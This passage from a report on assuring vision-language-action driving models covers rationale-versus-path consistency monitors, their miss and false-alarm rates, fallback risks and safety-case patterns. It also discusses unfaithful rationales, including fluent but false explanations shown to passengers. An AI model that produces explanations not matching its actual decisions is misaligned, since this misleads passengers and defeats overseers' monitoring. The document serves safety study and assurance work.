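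The estimate also leaves out the plans whose rationale was unsound. The full set of 150 pairs included 17 unsafe plans, 8 of them with an unsound rationale. If all 8 matched their mistaken text, as they would if the same vision error affected both, the check would catch only 7 of the 17, a 1.7-fold reduction in unsafe plans. If none of them matched, it would catch 15, an 8.5-fold reduction.

These factors apply to plans rather than accidents, and Alpamayo 1.5 replans so often that a better plan may replace an unsafe one before the car has followed much of it. Yu and colleagues tested their monitors on recorded outputs, so alarms never affected the driving. They say their results therefore do not show whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer.

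The perfect check would also raise 19 false alarms for the 7 unsafe plans it caught, and each one would trigger a fallback. Suppose that a fallback goes wrong with probability *q*, meaning that it is as dangerous as an unsafe plan. The number of unsafe outcomes per 100 plans is then

2 + (7 + 19) × *q*.

Without the monitor it is 9, so the monitor stops helping once *q* exceeds 7/26, or 27%. The lane-aware monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge raised 18 false alarms, and its limit is 28%. With Jev 1.14, the only judge fast enough to check nearly every plan, the monitor raised 38 false alarms, and the limit falls to 16%.

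These limits, which any reasonable fallback would meet, apply to a benchmark in which 9% of the plans were unsafe. Suppose that on ordinary roads only one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, and that the check still catches 78% of unsafe plans and flags 21% of safe ones. In 10,000 plans, it would prevent 0.78 unsafe plans and trigger about 2,100 needless fallbacks. The check would do more harm than good unless fewer than one fallback in 2,700 went wrong. Ordinary scenes are probably easier to judge, so the false-alarm rate might be far lower. If it were 1%, the limit would still be about one fallback in 130.

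Detecting a fault in time does not guarantee that a fallback will keep the car safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated episodes in which the framework failed to rescue a car from a fault. The fallback activated in all 30, and 24 ended in a failure of the vehicle's own safety. The study attributes the failures to weak recovery in dense traffic and tight layouts, not to slow detection. Because it examined only failed episodes, these figures do not give the share of all fallbacks that fail.

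The monitor could respond to an alarm with something milder than a fallback, such as asking the model to plan again, choosing the most cautious of several candidate paths, or slowing the car slightly until the next plan arrives. A needless slowdown after a false alarm makes the trip slower and less comfortable but is seldom dangerous, although sudden braking in front of a close follower can be. Yu and colleagues suggest setting the alarm threshold according to how disruptive the response is, using the strictest setting only for a fallback manoeuvre. But at that setting, the lane-aware monitor missed most of the inconsistent plans.

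### Safety-case patterns for SimLingo

The review in *VLM-CASE* (2026) covers several ways of connecting vision-language models to driving and finds that none of these architectures carries a safety guarantee within its structure. The assurance therefore has to come from an argument about the whole system, and Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, set out the beginnings of one for SimLingo. (Gerhard Yu leads this group at York University in Toronto; Tian Yu leads the work on monitors.)

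RAISE, the method developed by Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard procedure in the car industry. The analyst lists the system's functions, considers how each could fail in each driving situation, and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. For SimLingo, the researchers list five functions: processing camera information, reaching the destination, commenting on the current driving scenario, aligning the action space, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They combine these with nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

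The results go into a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams how a main goal breaks down into smaller goals until evidence can support each one. The main goal, limited to the CARLA simulator, is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The safety case uses two reusable patterns, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones, with a separate sub-goal for each situation. To support the second pattern, the group extended the hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

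In this safety case, language is mainly a source of danger. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, and the argument has to show that the car would refuse. The same instruction can be safe at one moment and dangerous the next, so Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that every instruction needs an explicit label in its context. This is a version of the obey-or-ignore problem in which the text comes from a passenger.

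SimLingo's commentary has a much smaller role. It is one of the five functions, but neither pattern uses it as evidence that the car drives safely, and the group leaves explainability to future work. Leaving the commentary out of the argument about driving is sound for SimLingo, because Renz and colleagues found no significant change in its driving score when they switched the commentary off. A separate goal, that the commentary does not mislead passengers, would need evidence of grounding and consistency.

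The published patterns provide a structure for a safety argument, but their value depends on the evidence used to support it. Renz and colleagues reported a 73% average success rate at following instructions under lenient rules, which would be weak support for a goal that the car accepts safe instructions.

### What passengers and regulators could be told

Informing people is the use with the most direct commercial appeal. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues write that explanations help passengers understand what the car is doing and make them feel safer. A fluent but false explanation can also make passengers feel safer, and they may then be slower to object when the car makes a mistake.

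The wording of a display message determines what the developer has to prove. "Red light ahead, stopping" states a fact and a manoeuvre, so the developer has to show that the text matches the scene (grounding) and the car's action (consistency). "Stopping because the light is red" adds a causal claim about the light, which the developer can test by editing the image to turn the light green. "Stopping because I decided the light is red" claims that the written decision produced the path, which the developer can test only by changing the text and checking whether the path changes. The first message would serve most passengers as well as the other two.

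So far, NVIDIA has described the text as an aid to auditing and run-time checks, and Waymo's researchers have described it as an aid to explainability. These descriptions appear in a product page and two research papers, not in safety cases, and they do not specify which claim the text would support. A regulator who receives rationales as evidence should therefore ask the developer which of the five uses it intends, and request the tests that use requires.

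### When the model changes

A safety case for a mechanical part can stay valid for years because the part stays the same. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on models that other companies maintain and update, sometimes without notice, so the safety case may no longer cover the version in use. A carmaker that downloads published weights, as with the Alpamayo models, can keep a version fixed, but it then has to choose between an older model with safety evidence and a newer one that may drive better.

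The evidence goes out of date quickly. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026, less than five months after Alpamayo 1.5. Yu and colleagues had already collected their data from Alpamayo 1.5 when the successor became usable in their simulator, and they caution that it may reason differently. Their human labels can't be reused for the new model, because each label applies to a specific pair of rationale and path, and the new model generates new pairs.

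An update can also improve one property and weaken another. In the comparison by Foutter and colleagues, reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths but not its reasoning. A developer who tracked only driving scores would have missed this. The last round of training made Jain and colleagues' fact-writing model more accurate about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles, but the gain from the fact check on navhard fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. A developer therefore has to repeat both the driving test and the test of the facts after an update.

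Some future models may not write rationales at all. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) cites the weak match between text and action as a reason to replace the text with learned vectors that represent possible actions and predicted scenes. A passenger or a consistency monitor could not read those vectors directly. If a developer moved to such a design, a safety case built on readable rationales would lose its evidence. A safety case built on tests of the driving and independent checks of the path would keep its structure, but the developer would have to repeat the tests.
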